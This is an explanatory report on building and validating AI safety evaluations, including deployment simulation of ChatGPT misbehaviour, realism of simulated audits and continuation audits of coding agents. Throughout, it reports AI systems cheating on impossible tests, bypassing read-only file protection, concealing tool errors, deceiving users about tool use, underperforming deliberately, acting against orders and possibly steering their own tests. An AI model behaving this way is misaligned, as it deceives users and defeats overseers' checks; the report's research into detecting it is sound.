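The two versions rank the models similarly despite their very different scores. The rank correlation for F1 is 0.86, which Wang and colleagues take as support for using synthetic errors to compare models. But first place changes from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Qwen3.5-397B, and Claude Opus 4.6 ties with GPT-5.4 on real errors but scores only a fifth as high as GPT-5.4 on synthetic ones.

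### When rankings agree

A high correlation is easiest to obtain when the models differ widely in ability. Qiu and colleagues report strong correlations between 14 models' scores on a synthetic benchmark and the same models' detection of natural errors. The models range from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and almost any reasonable test would rank Gemini above Llama. A developer choosing between two leading models needs to know whether a small difference in benchmark scores predicts a difference in detecting natural errors, and a correlation across the whole range provides little evidence of that.

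Training models on synthetic errors is a stricter test of whether those errors resemble others. Qiu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on 5,000 pairs from their benchmark. Both improved on new items from the benchmark. On test sets from other researchers, they improved on Chinese text but did worse on English text and on records of agents' actions. This shows that what the models learned was partly specific to one way of making errors. Because some of the outside test sets are also synthetic, the result doesn't show how much the benchmark's errors differ from those found in real use.

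In *OptArgus*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared two detectors of errors in optimisation models, which are mathematical descriptions of problems such as planning deliveries at the lowest cost. One detector checks everything in a single pass, and the other, called OptArgus, divides the work among specialised agents. They tested both on 484 correct models, 1,266 with one injected error each, and 6,292 that 13 language models wrote and experts labelled.

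OptArgus did better than the single-pass detector on all three sets. Its first diagnosis named the right broad category for 76.7% of the injected errors, compared with 72.3% for the single-pass detector. On the natural set, its F1 for deciding whether there was any error was 0.617, compared with 0.521. These scores measure different tasks, so comparing them does not show whether injected or natural errors are harder. The largest difference was on the correct models, where OptArgus reported no errors in 85.3% of cases and the single-pass detector in only 48.3%. False alarms may therefore account for much of the gap on the natural set, and a benchmark with only injected errors would not have measured them.

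The natural set also shows which errors language models tend to make. Errors in the objective, such as minimising a quantity that should be maximised, made up 4% of the experts' labels, while errors in the variables made up 46%. The researchers' list of possible errors has 83 types, 22% of which concern the objective. A benchmark that gave each type equal weight would therefore overrepresent objective errors about sixfold.

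### Forecasting misbehaviour in ChatGPT

Developers can make a more direct comparison because they have records of what their models did for users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, involving four OpenAI models. A grader model judged the last reply in each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden sexual content and deceiving users about tool use.

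One study compared two ways of forecasting how often a new model would misbehave. The first, OpenAI's existing Challenging Prompts tests, uses real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved, which makes the tests semi-natural in Belikova and Rykov's terms. The second, deployment simulation, takes a random sample of recent conversations and has the new model write the next reply.

The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where both methods applied and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The Challenging Prompts did so in 7, about as many as guessing would. Using real prompts is evidently not enough if they are chosen for difficulty, because a model can improve on prompts that earlier models failed while getting worse on others.

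For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates. The simulation came closer to the real rates than the Challenging Prompts did in six of nine categories. The researchers also compared it with a simple forecast that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better.

Williams and colleagues point out that it did better than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer cannot know before release which categories those will be. Choosing them afterwards also puts the no-change forecast at a disadvantage, because it is wrong by at least that factor in every one.

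The forecasts and the real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is high partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others in every model. The no-change forecast would also capture these differences.

The largest error concerned *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers had GPT-5.4 repeat its own real conversations in the test set-up and found that most of the error came from differences between that set-up and the live product. They suspect that the main difference was in the software that generated the replies. If the set-up had matched the product, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. Differences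 between the test set-up and the product can therefore make a forecast inaccurate even when every prompt is real.

For the typical category, the failure rate in real use varied more while a single model was in use than it changed from one model to the next, though updates to the system prompt may account for some of this. A single-number forecast may therefore not be able to get much closer than within a factor of two.

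The rates also depend on the grader, whose false alarms can outnumber real cases when the misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a new model misbehaves in 30 of every 100,000 replies, the forecast is 10, and the grader wrongly flags another 100 in both cases, a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. The measured rates are then 130 and 110 per 100,000, so a threefold error looks like an 18% error. OpenAI had validated its graders, but even a false-alarm rate this low would hide most of the difference. People could check a sample of the flagged replies to estimate how many are real.

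In the same study, GPT-5.2 easily told OpenAI's usual tests from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of tests as evaluations, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The total variation distance between each group of tests and real use is therefore at least 0.93, though much of it is due to subject matter and format. GPT-5.2 often relied on obvious cues such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it misclassified were mostly from users trying out a model's abilities or seeking help with schoolwork.

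### What conversation records leave out

Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, employees, programmers using OpenAI's API or Codex coding tool, and conversations with attached files. The results therefore provide little evidence about companies that let a model act on their systems, where a failure could do more damage than in a chat. People with harmful plans may also be more likely to use temporary chats or withhold their data, so the sample may underrepresent natural harmful requests.

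Some failures are so rare that a sample of real conversations may not contain any. If a failure occurs once in a million conversations, a sample of 300,000 has about a 26% chance of containing an example, and a developer would need three million for a 95% chance. The researchers designed their test for new kinds of misbehaviour to find only those occurring at least three times in 100,000. Constructed items remain the only practical way to test how a model responds to very rare situations, such as a request for help with a biological weapon, although they cannot show how often those situations arise.

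Privacy also prevents outsiders from repeating the work. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) addresses this problem with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had three newer models continue 100,000 of these conversations each. The resulting forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. When the forecasts were used to predict which of two models would misbehave more often, they were right 64% of the time, which is better than guessing but too unreliable for a decision about one model. Outside researchers also lack access to the models' private reasoning. Without it, the average error for deceptive and similar behaviour rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, but the difference was not statistically significant.

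### Turning an observed failure into a test

A developer can forecast the rate of a failure only after someone has thought to look for it. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find new failures from the way users respond. This can reveal problems that no test designer imagined, but it can miss poor work that users don't notice.

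People who use a model in their own work may notice failures that tests miss. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed failures that the company's pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests based on those failures.

A matched comparison could measure a failure first noticed in real use. If staff notice that a new model often gives up early on projects about one subject, the developer could write each of a set of coding tasks in two versions that differ only in the stated purpose of the work. If the model completed 20% of the versions that mention the subject and 30% of the others, while an earlier model completed 30% of both, the lower completion rate on that subject would be specific to the new model.

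In this invented example, the stated purpose is the target edit, and the earlier model partly serves as a control. If the versions that mention the subject were just longer or harder to understand, the earlier model would probably do worse on them too. But the earlier model's result would not rule out a cue in the wording that only the new model responds to. If staff had seen the same behaviour before anyone wrote the test, that would be stronger evidence that the edit had reproduced the real problem.

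The developer could not tell from the ten-point gap how often the model underperforms in staff members' ordinary work, where tasks and wording vary. A lower score also would not show that the model had concealed anything, because that depends on what it told the user. Counting an automatic monitor's flags would underestimate the rate if the monitor misclassified deliberate underperformance as honest failure. To estimate the true rate, the developer would need experts to redo a random sample of the model's real assignments and compare the results.

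## Ways of building test items that carry fewer artifacts

Evaluators can rarely wait for enough natural failures to accumulate, so most will keep constructing items. They can take more of each item from real use and check their edits for artifacts. Much of the recent work on this uses Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic that runs safety tests as simulated conversations. One model, the auditor, receives a short instruction, called a seed, that describes a situation to create. The auditor plays the user and makes up the output of any software tools. The model under test, the target, acts inside this simulation, and a third model scores the transcript. The auditor invents nearly everything the target sees, so it can introduce artifacts at many points.

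### Real code and tools in an invented scenario

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) distinguishes between cues from the task and cues from the environment. A scenario may look like a test because it gives the model unusual authority or contradictory goals, and removing those features would change what it tests. Inconsistent tool outputs and obviously placed bait are avoidable flaws in the simulation.

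Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, tried to remove the avoidable flaws by giving the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt. They measured the effect with the realism win rate, the share of pairs in which a judge model finds the test transcript more realistic than a real one. The win rate would be about 50% if the judge could not tell the two kinds apart.

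Their five scenarios resembled ImpossibleBench. Each contained a real bug to fix, a check that no code could satisfy, and an instruction to leave the tests alone. Across 50 audits, the real materials raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. The formula that gives a minimum total variation distance (TV) from an AUROC also works for a judge's accuracy on pairs, and it gives a TV of at least 0.70 without the materials and at least 0.19 with them. These figures depend on a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and on 25 real sessions, all from one of the researchers.

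After the change, when the judge correctly identified a test, it flagged the transcript as too clean far less often. But it flagged inconsistent tool output slightly more often, probably because the auditor had a more complicated environment to keep track of.

The target in these audits, also Sonnet 4.5, did not cheat significantly more or less often in the more realistic versions. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more in them, but with wide margins of error. The earlier artifacts may have had little influence on cheating, or the remaining ones may still have been enough to let the model recognise the test. Kissane and colleagues note that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain it is in real use.

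Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, later found that real code did change the result. They tested four combinations of auditor and target with and without a real codebase. In the two combinations where cheating was common enough for a drop to be measurable, the codebase lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8 on a ten-point scale. They then ran the scenarios and library from Kissane and colleagues, and scores fell in three of the four combinations. The differences were not significant with a yes-or-no grader, which may explain why the original study found no effect.

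A lower score could mean that the original test understated safety, since a model may take shortcuts in a toy problem that it would not take in a real project. But Slater and colleagues acknowledge that the codebase may also have restricted the auditor to weaker scenarios. The auditor's information also affects the scores. Cheating scores in their own scenario rose when they gave the auditor only the abstract of the ImpossibleBench paper.

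A more realistic test may also produce less misbehaviour because the bait is easier to miss. After Anthropic's researchers moved the bait later in the conversation and surrounded it with ordinary material, some models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Judging by the transcripts, these models seem to have missed the bait. An evaluator therefore needs to record whether the target encountered the opportunity to misbehave, and should not count a missed opportunity as good behaviour.

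Adding real materials did little to improve an implausible scenario. In one audit, the target learned that a new version would replace it and had a chance to block its shutdown. The win rate stayed near zero with the real materials alone. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials as well raised it to 19.3%.

Real conversations can look like tests too. Kissane and colleagues had the judge compare real transcripts with each other, and it consistently rated harmful requests from WildChat as less realistic than ordinary coding sessions. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. An evaluator building a test of harmful requests should therefore measure the win rate of natural harmful requests against ordinary sessions and compare the constructed requests with that rate. A 50% target would be too high, because natural harmful requests would not reach it either.

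The approach also helped less when the item was just a user's message. Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor examples of real messages from people in unusual or vulnerable situations and asked it to write sycophancy tests inspired by them. The win rate of the messages it wrote did not rise substantially. The auditor still has to write each new message itself, whereas a codebase can go into a test almost unchanged.

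### Feedback from the model under test

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, published in September 2026, describes two further techniques. The first, *critique refinement*, revises everything the auditor does before the target sees it:

1. The auditor drafts its next message or tool output.
2. A second copy of the target model criticises the draft and explains how to make it look more like real use.
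3. The auditor revises the draft, and a copy of the target model chooses the more realistic version.
4. After two rounds of this in each of four parallel attempts, the four winners compete in a knockout, and the audit continues with the best one.

The other technique, called DISH, places the target inside the coding program that its customers use, such as Claude Code. The system prompt, tool definitions and automatic reminders are then real, although the auditor still supplies the rest. The researchers tested DISH only on coding scenarios, so the starting win rates differ between the columns:

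| Target | Critique refinement | DISH |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% → 26% | 9% → 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% → 7% | 2% → 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% → 6% | 0.1% → 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% → 23% | 1% → 3% |

With DISH, only the gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. Combining the two techniques gave the highest win rate for every target in the coding scenarios, but it was only 9% for GPT-5.5. Each target judged its own audits, so the rows differ in judges as well as audits. Opus 4.8 may have a lower win rate than Sonnet 4.6 because it is better at spotting tests.

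Implausible tasks do not account for all of the remaining gap. In another experiment, the auditor received the first message of a real coding session and had to recreate the rest. The judge then compared the recreation with the original, so both transcripts concerned the same ordinary task. Even with the better of the two techniques, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 preferred the recreation less than 20% of the time.

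Critique refinement also made audits drift from their intended purpose. Scores for how closely audits followed their seeds (from 0 to 1) fell from 0.88 to 0.73 when GPT-5.5 was the target, and by less for the other targets. GPT-5.5 considered the test's specific goal in only 9% of its criticisms, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. When Opus 4.8 replaced it as critic, the audits of GPT-5.5 stayed closer to their purpose. Win rates still improved in audits that followed their seeds, so drift does not explain the gains.

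After refinement, general scores for concerning behaviour rose for both Claude models and Gemini but fell for GPT-5.5. In one scenario, the target was a shopping assistant on an illegal drug market. The original version made this explicit, and every target refused the first request. The refined version read like ordinary retail software, and Sonnet 4.6 searched for sellers and ranked them before stopping itself a turn later. The original version had made Sonnet 4.6 look safer than it was, and the alarming wording in AdvBench may have the same effect.

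GPT-5.5's score fell largely because the refined audits no longer put it under extreme pressure. In the original version of a power-station scenario, it found falsified pollution reports, was ordered to stand down, and notified the regulator anyway. In the refined version, emissions stayed within the permit and the manager was reachable, so it raised a single alert through the proper channel. It may have behaved better because the scenario was more believable, but it also had much less reason to do anything drastic, and comparing the two versions cannot separate these explanations.

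### Optimising against a judge

A higher win rate may mean that an item has fewer artifacts, or only that it has fewer of the artifacts the judge detects. Critique refinement uses the target model as critic, selector and final judge of realism. This is reasonable if the concern is that the target will recognise the test, because a cue that only another model would detect is then harmless.

This argument does not cover artifacts that affect behaviour without revealing that the model is being tested, such as a confusing pronoun or an instruction that nobody would write. A model may also fail to mention a cue when asked to criticise a draft and still respond to it during the audit. The procedure also gives a model influence over its own test, so a model that wanted to pass could steer the auditor away from situations in which it would misbehave. The researchers saw no sign of such steering,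 but they did not investigate it. Steering would affect the scores in much the same way as the drift in GPT-5.5's audits, though careless feedback is the simpler explanation for that drift.

Choosing the best of several drafts also favours lucky ones. To compare with critique refinement, the researchers ran long audits with several branches and selected the branch with the highest win rate. For Sonnet 4.6, the selected branches scored 26% on the comparisons used to choose them but 18% on comparisons held back. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 4.6% and 1.6%. Ordinary audits scored 2.0%, so the apparent gain over them was luck. Xiong and colleagues faced a similar risk when they kept whichever of seven rewrites scored best on a single probe.

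Holding back some comparisons removes the effect of chance, but it doesn't reveal artifacts that the judge consistently misses. To find those, the evaluator has to keep at least one other detector out of construction, such as a model from another company, a word-count classifier or a group of people. If these detectors find artifacts that the judge used in construction misses, the optimisation has hidden the artifacts from that judge without removing them.

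Refinement also takes a lot of compute. The full version uses about as much as letting the auditor take 235 turns instead of 30. When the researchers used a similar amount on longer audits, the worst branch showed more concerning behaviour than critique refinement did, but it was less realistic. A developer searching for any possible failure might prefer the longer audits, while one estimating behaviour in real use has more reason to choose refinement.

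### Continuing a real session

An evaluator can also start with a real session and invent only the end. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 sessions from SWE-Chat, a public collection of work with coding agents. A language model chose a natural stopping point in each session. An auditor then played the user for up to three more exchanges and steered the work towards a situation where the agent being tested might exceed its instructions. In one situation, a file that the agent needed to change was read-only.

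They measured realism on 90 of their 900 audits, built from ten of the sessions. The continued sessions had a win rate of 0.42, compared with 0.43 for the original sessions. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.040 below the originals to 0.015 above. Audits that the same auditor model invented from scratch reached only 0.29. Cutting the transcripts to equal length made little difference, with 0.44 for the continuations and 0.45 for the originals. That check matters because judges sometimes rely on length, as Kissane and colleagues noticed when a judge picked out tests because they were longer than the WildChat conversations beside them.

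These results show that adding a short continuation barely lowers the realism of a whole transcript, but not that the continuation itself looks real. The judge also read the genuine beginning, which was probably much of the text, since the 100 sessions had a median of eight turns. Differences between sessions accounted for 92% of the variation in win rate, as one would expect if the judge relied mainly on the genuine part. The judge and the auditor were also the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which may not detect its own habits. A stricter check would show a judge only what follows the cut and compare it with what the real user did next, which the dataset already contains.

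Some traces remained, and output from one target, Kimi K3, included a remark that an identifier in a tool's output looked like a fake value. All the sessions had begun with Claude models but continued with targets that were not, so a target might have detected that it had not written the earlier replies attributed to it. Still, only five of the 900 transcripts contained even a tentative remark about being tested, compared with one of 100 untouched sessions.

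A realistic item can still have a doubtful answer key. The three targets worked around the read-only file's protection in 87% to 94% of audits. Lim and Neo recognised that a model might reasonably see the error as a broken setting to repair, so they repeated the audits with a written project rule against editing such files or changing their permissions. With the rule in place, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never bypassed the protection, while Kimi K3 still did so in 13 of 100 audits. The first version had mostly measured how models interpret an ambiguous error message, and checking the item for realism would not have revealed this.

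### Edits written by people and by models

Many safety tests consist of single prompts, and language models increasingly write the edits. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) compared model-written items with human-written ones in two reading tests. CondaQA tests whether a model understands negation, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities. GPT-4 Turbo wrote new questions and edits for passages from both tests.

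Sixteen language researchers then compared the two kinds without knowing which was which. They judged 77% of the model's paraphrases valid, compared with 65% of the human ones, and generally preferred the model's work because it followed the guidelines more closely. People did better on some edits, such as those that added a reasoning step. The researchers judged 84% of these valid when people wrote them and 78% when the model did, and one of the paper's authors accepted only 53% of the model's.

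The model's items were also mostly easier. On CondaQA, o3-mini answered every version of a question correctly for 52% of the model-written sets and 42% of the human ones. Llama 3.3 was the exception, falling from 51% on the human sets to 36% on the model-written ones, which took it from first to last among the five models tested. The percentages imply only about 43 sets of each kind, so the exact order is uncertain, but a developer choosing between these models could have picked a different one with model-written items than with human-written ones.

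The same tendency could matter in safety tests, which Gill and colleagues did not study. A model that deletes a fact might delete the most obvious one and leave a gap that any reader would notice. The test would then overstate how well models detect the gaps that people leave by accident. Checking whether each edit is valid would not reveal the problem, because an edit that leaves an obvious gap is still valid.

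Human work was also still needed alongside the model. Gill and colleagues paid $1,744 for 1,242 answers, which they used to remove ambiguous questions. Their pilot checks were too small to be reliable. All 16 DROP questions in the last pilot were valid, which is compatible with a true rate as low as 83%, and only 88.7% were valid in a larger sample.

### Making the two versions comparable

If an evaluator has a model rewrite only the edited version of an item, the test measures the effect of the rewriting together with the effect of the target edit. Matton and colleagues avoid this by having the same editor write a version of every text for each value of the attribute. In a test of patient gender, the editor would write both a male and a female version, even if the patient in the original text was already male. The editor's habits, such as tidier punctuation, then appear in both versions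 and largely cancel out in the comparison.

This fails if one value needs heavier editing than the other. Changing "he" to "she" replaces one word, but removing every sign of gender may require new sentences. As a warning sign, Matton and colleagues suggest checking whether a language model nearly always assigns a higher probability to the text with one value than to the text with the other. If it does, the edits may differ in length or fluency, or that value may just be more common. Passing both versions through an editor can also move both further from natural text, even as it makes them more alike.

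The versions within a pair should be about equally long, and the constructed items as a group should have about the same spread of lengths as natural cases. Padding short items with filler would meet both requirements but create a new artifact, so it is better to select originals of suitable length. Edits that match exactly in length can still differ in how disruptive they are, as the experiments with matched paraphrases showed.

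Format can have a larger effect than wording. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave models the same items as multiple-choice and as open-ended questions. In the open-ended format, models avoided sycophancy 19.6 percentage points more often and scored 4.8 points higher on a bias test. If a benchmark's harmful items were all open-ended and its harmless ones all multiple-choice, format alone could produce a difference between them. Writing both kinds of item in both formats, as in the 2×2 probe study, separates the effect of format from the effect of content, though it does not remove the format effect.

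The evaluator should also use the same scoring method for every format where possible. Gringras extracted the chosen letter from multiple-choice answers but used a judge model for open-ended ones, so the gaps between formats may partly reflect the difference in scoring. In the same study, replacing the judge with a search for words typical of refusals would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five findings.

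Rewriting can also give the answer away. A model that rewrites a question may include the solution, and an evaluator may give a folder a revealing name such as "missing_file_test". The partial-input check described earlier can expose such leaks. The evaluator should run it after the last edit, because any edit can introduce a new leak.

Finally, someone other than the item's author has to confirm that the target edit changes the correct answer and that the neutral edit does not. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, presents 18 test items about which instructions a model should obey, and acknowledges that they lack both independently checked answers and neutral edits. Automatic scoring needs checking too, because when nearly all replies are safe, a scorer can agree with people most of the time and still miss every failure. In the same study, a judge model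 was shown the expected behaviour for each item, and its agreement with the author's labels ranged from 67% to 98% depending on the kind of label, but it agreed with none of the labels that marked a safety risk or a partial success.

### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an office assistant admits that a document is missing or invents its contents. All the figures in this example are invented. The test will have 200 items, and the evaluator builds them as follows:

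1. People who agree to share their work supply 230 real folders, each with a request that depends on one document. No person supplies more than five.
2. A script makes three versions of each folder. The clean twin keeps every file, the target edit removes the document that the request needs, and the neutral edit removes an irrelevant file of similar size. The script repacks all three in the same way, so that file dates do not reveal which ones it changed.
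3. The evaluator randomly chooses half of the requests and rewrites them as formal instructions. The others stay in the user's own words. All three versions of a folder use the same request.
4. Two people independently check that the clean twin contains the answer, that removing the document makes the answer unavailable, and that the irrelevant file really is irrelevant. They discard 19 folders in which another file supplies the answer.
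5. A model receives the requests without any files. It answers 11 of them correctly because the documents are public, and the evaluator discards those too. This leaves 200.

The evaluator also finds 60 natural cases in which an assistant needed a document that was not there. The evaluator uses 20 of these to improve the test and sets the other 40 aside until the end. In the first detection check, a classifier separates the constructed missing-document items from the 20 natural cases with an AUROC of 0.81. The constructed requests mostly give the document's exact name, but people asking for a missing document often misremember its name, which is sometimes why the assistant cannot find the document. The evaluator makes some of the names vaguer in all three versions and has the two checkers recheck those items.

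A new classifier scores 0.64 against the 40 unused cases, with a margin of error of about 0.10. That estimate implies a total variation distance of at least 0.15, so the items are better but still recognisable.

The assistant then attempts every constructed item once and all 40 natural cases. The evaluator uses an automatic judge for the constructed items, and it reports that the assistant invented contents in 48 of the 200 missing-document items. People read all 48 replies and confirm 42. They also read 50 of the other 152 replies and find 4 inventions that the judge missed, which suggests about 12 in all 152. The corrected total is about 54, or 27%. The judge was right about 91% of the replies but missed more than a fifth of the inventions. People score the natural cases themselves, and the evaluator reports these results:

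| Items | Said the needed document was missing | Gave wrong or invented contents |
|---|---|---|
| Clean twins (200) | 2% | 3% |
| Irrelevant file removed (200) | 3% | 3% |
| Needed document removed (200) | 69% | 27% |
| Natural cases (40) | 60% | 38% |

The assistant reported a missing document 66 percentage points more often when the needed file was gone than when an irrelevant one was, so it was responding to the absence of the needed file, not just to any change in the folder. It made up the missing contents about 10 points more often in the natural cases, with a margin of error of about 17 points. The test may therefore overstate honesty by up to 27 points or understate it by up to 6.

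Format may explain part of the difference. The assistant invented contents for 21% of the formal requests and 33% of the informal ones. If nearly all the natural requests are informal, 33% is the fairer comparison, and the gap shrinks to about 5 points. But each format had only 100 missing-document items, so the 12-point difference between formats could be due to chance.

The evaluator also examines the record of the assistant's actions in the 42 confirmed inventions. In 30 of them, the assistant tried to open the document, received an error and did not tell the user. In the other 12, it never tried. The evaluator reports the two numbers separately because the assistant concealed a known problem in the 30 cases but may not have discovered one in the other 12.

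Each step has a cost and leaves some artifacts in place:

| Step | Cost | What it cannot remove |
|---|---|---|
| Collect 230 real folders | 77 hours | Differences between people who share their work and people who do not |
| Make twins and neutral edits with one script | 20 hours, and three times as many runs | Traces that all three versions share |
| Use two request formats | 10 hours | Effects of any format the test leaves out |
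| Check the answers independently | 38 hours | Mistakes that both checkers make |
| Run the requests without files | 211 short runs | Cues that reveal the test but not the answer |
| Find 60 natural cases | 25 hours, and access to many thousands of sessions | Bias towards failures that leave an error message or a complaint |
| Run the detection checks | 10 hours | Artifacts that the classifiers miss |
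| Have two people score 138 replies | 23 hours | Ambiguity in the scoring rule |

The work takes about 200 hours of staff time. Deleting one document from each of 200 folders and running an automatic judge might take a day, and would have given a single figure of 24%. Much of the extra time goes into work that other evaluators can reuse, if the report includes the 30 discarded folders and the reasons for discarding them, both detection scores, the scoring rule and the results for every version. However, once the evaluator revises the items in response to results on the 40 natural cases, the next version of the test needs a new set of natural cases.
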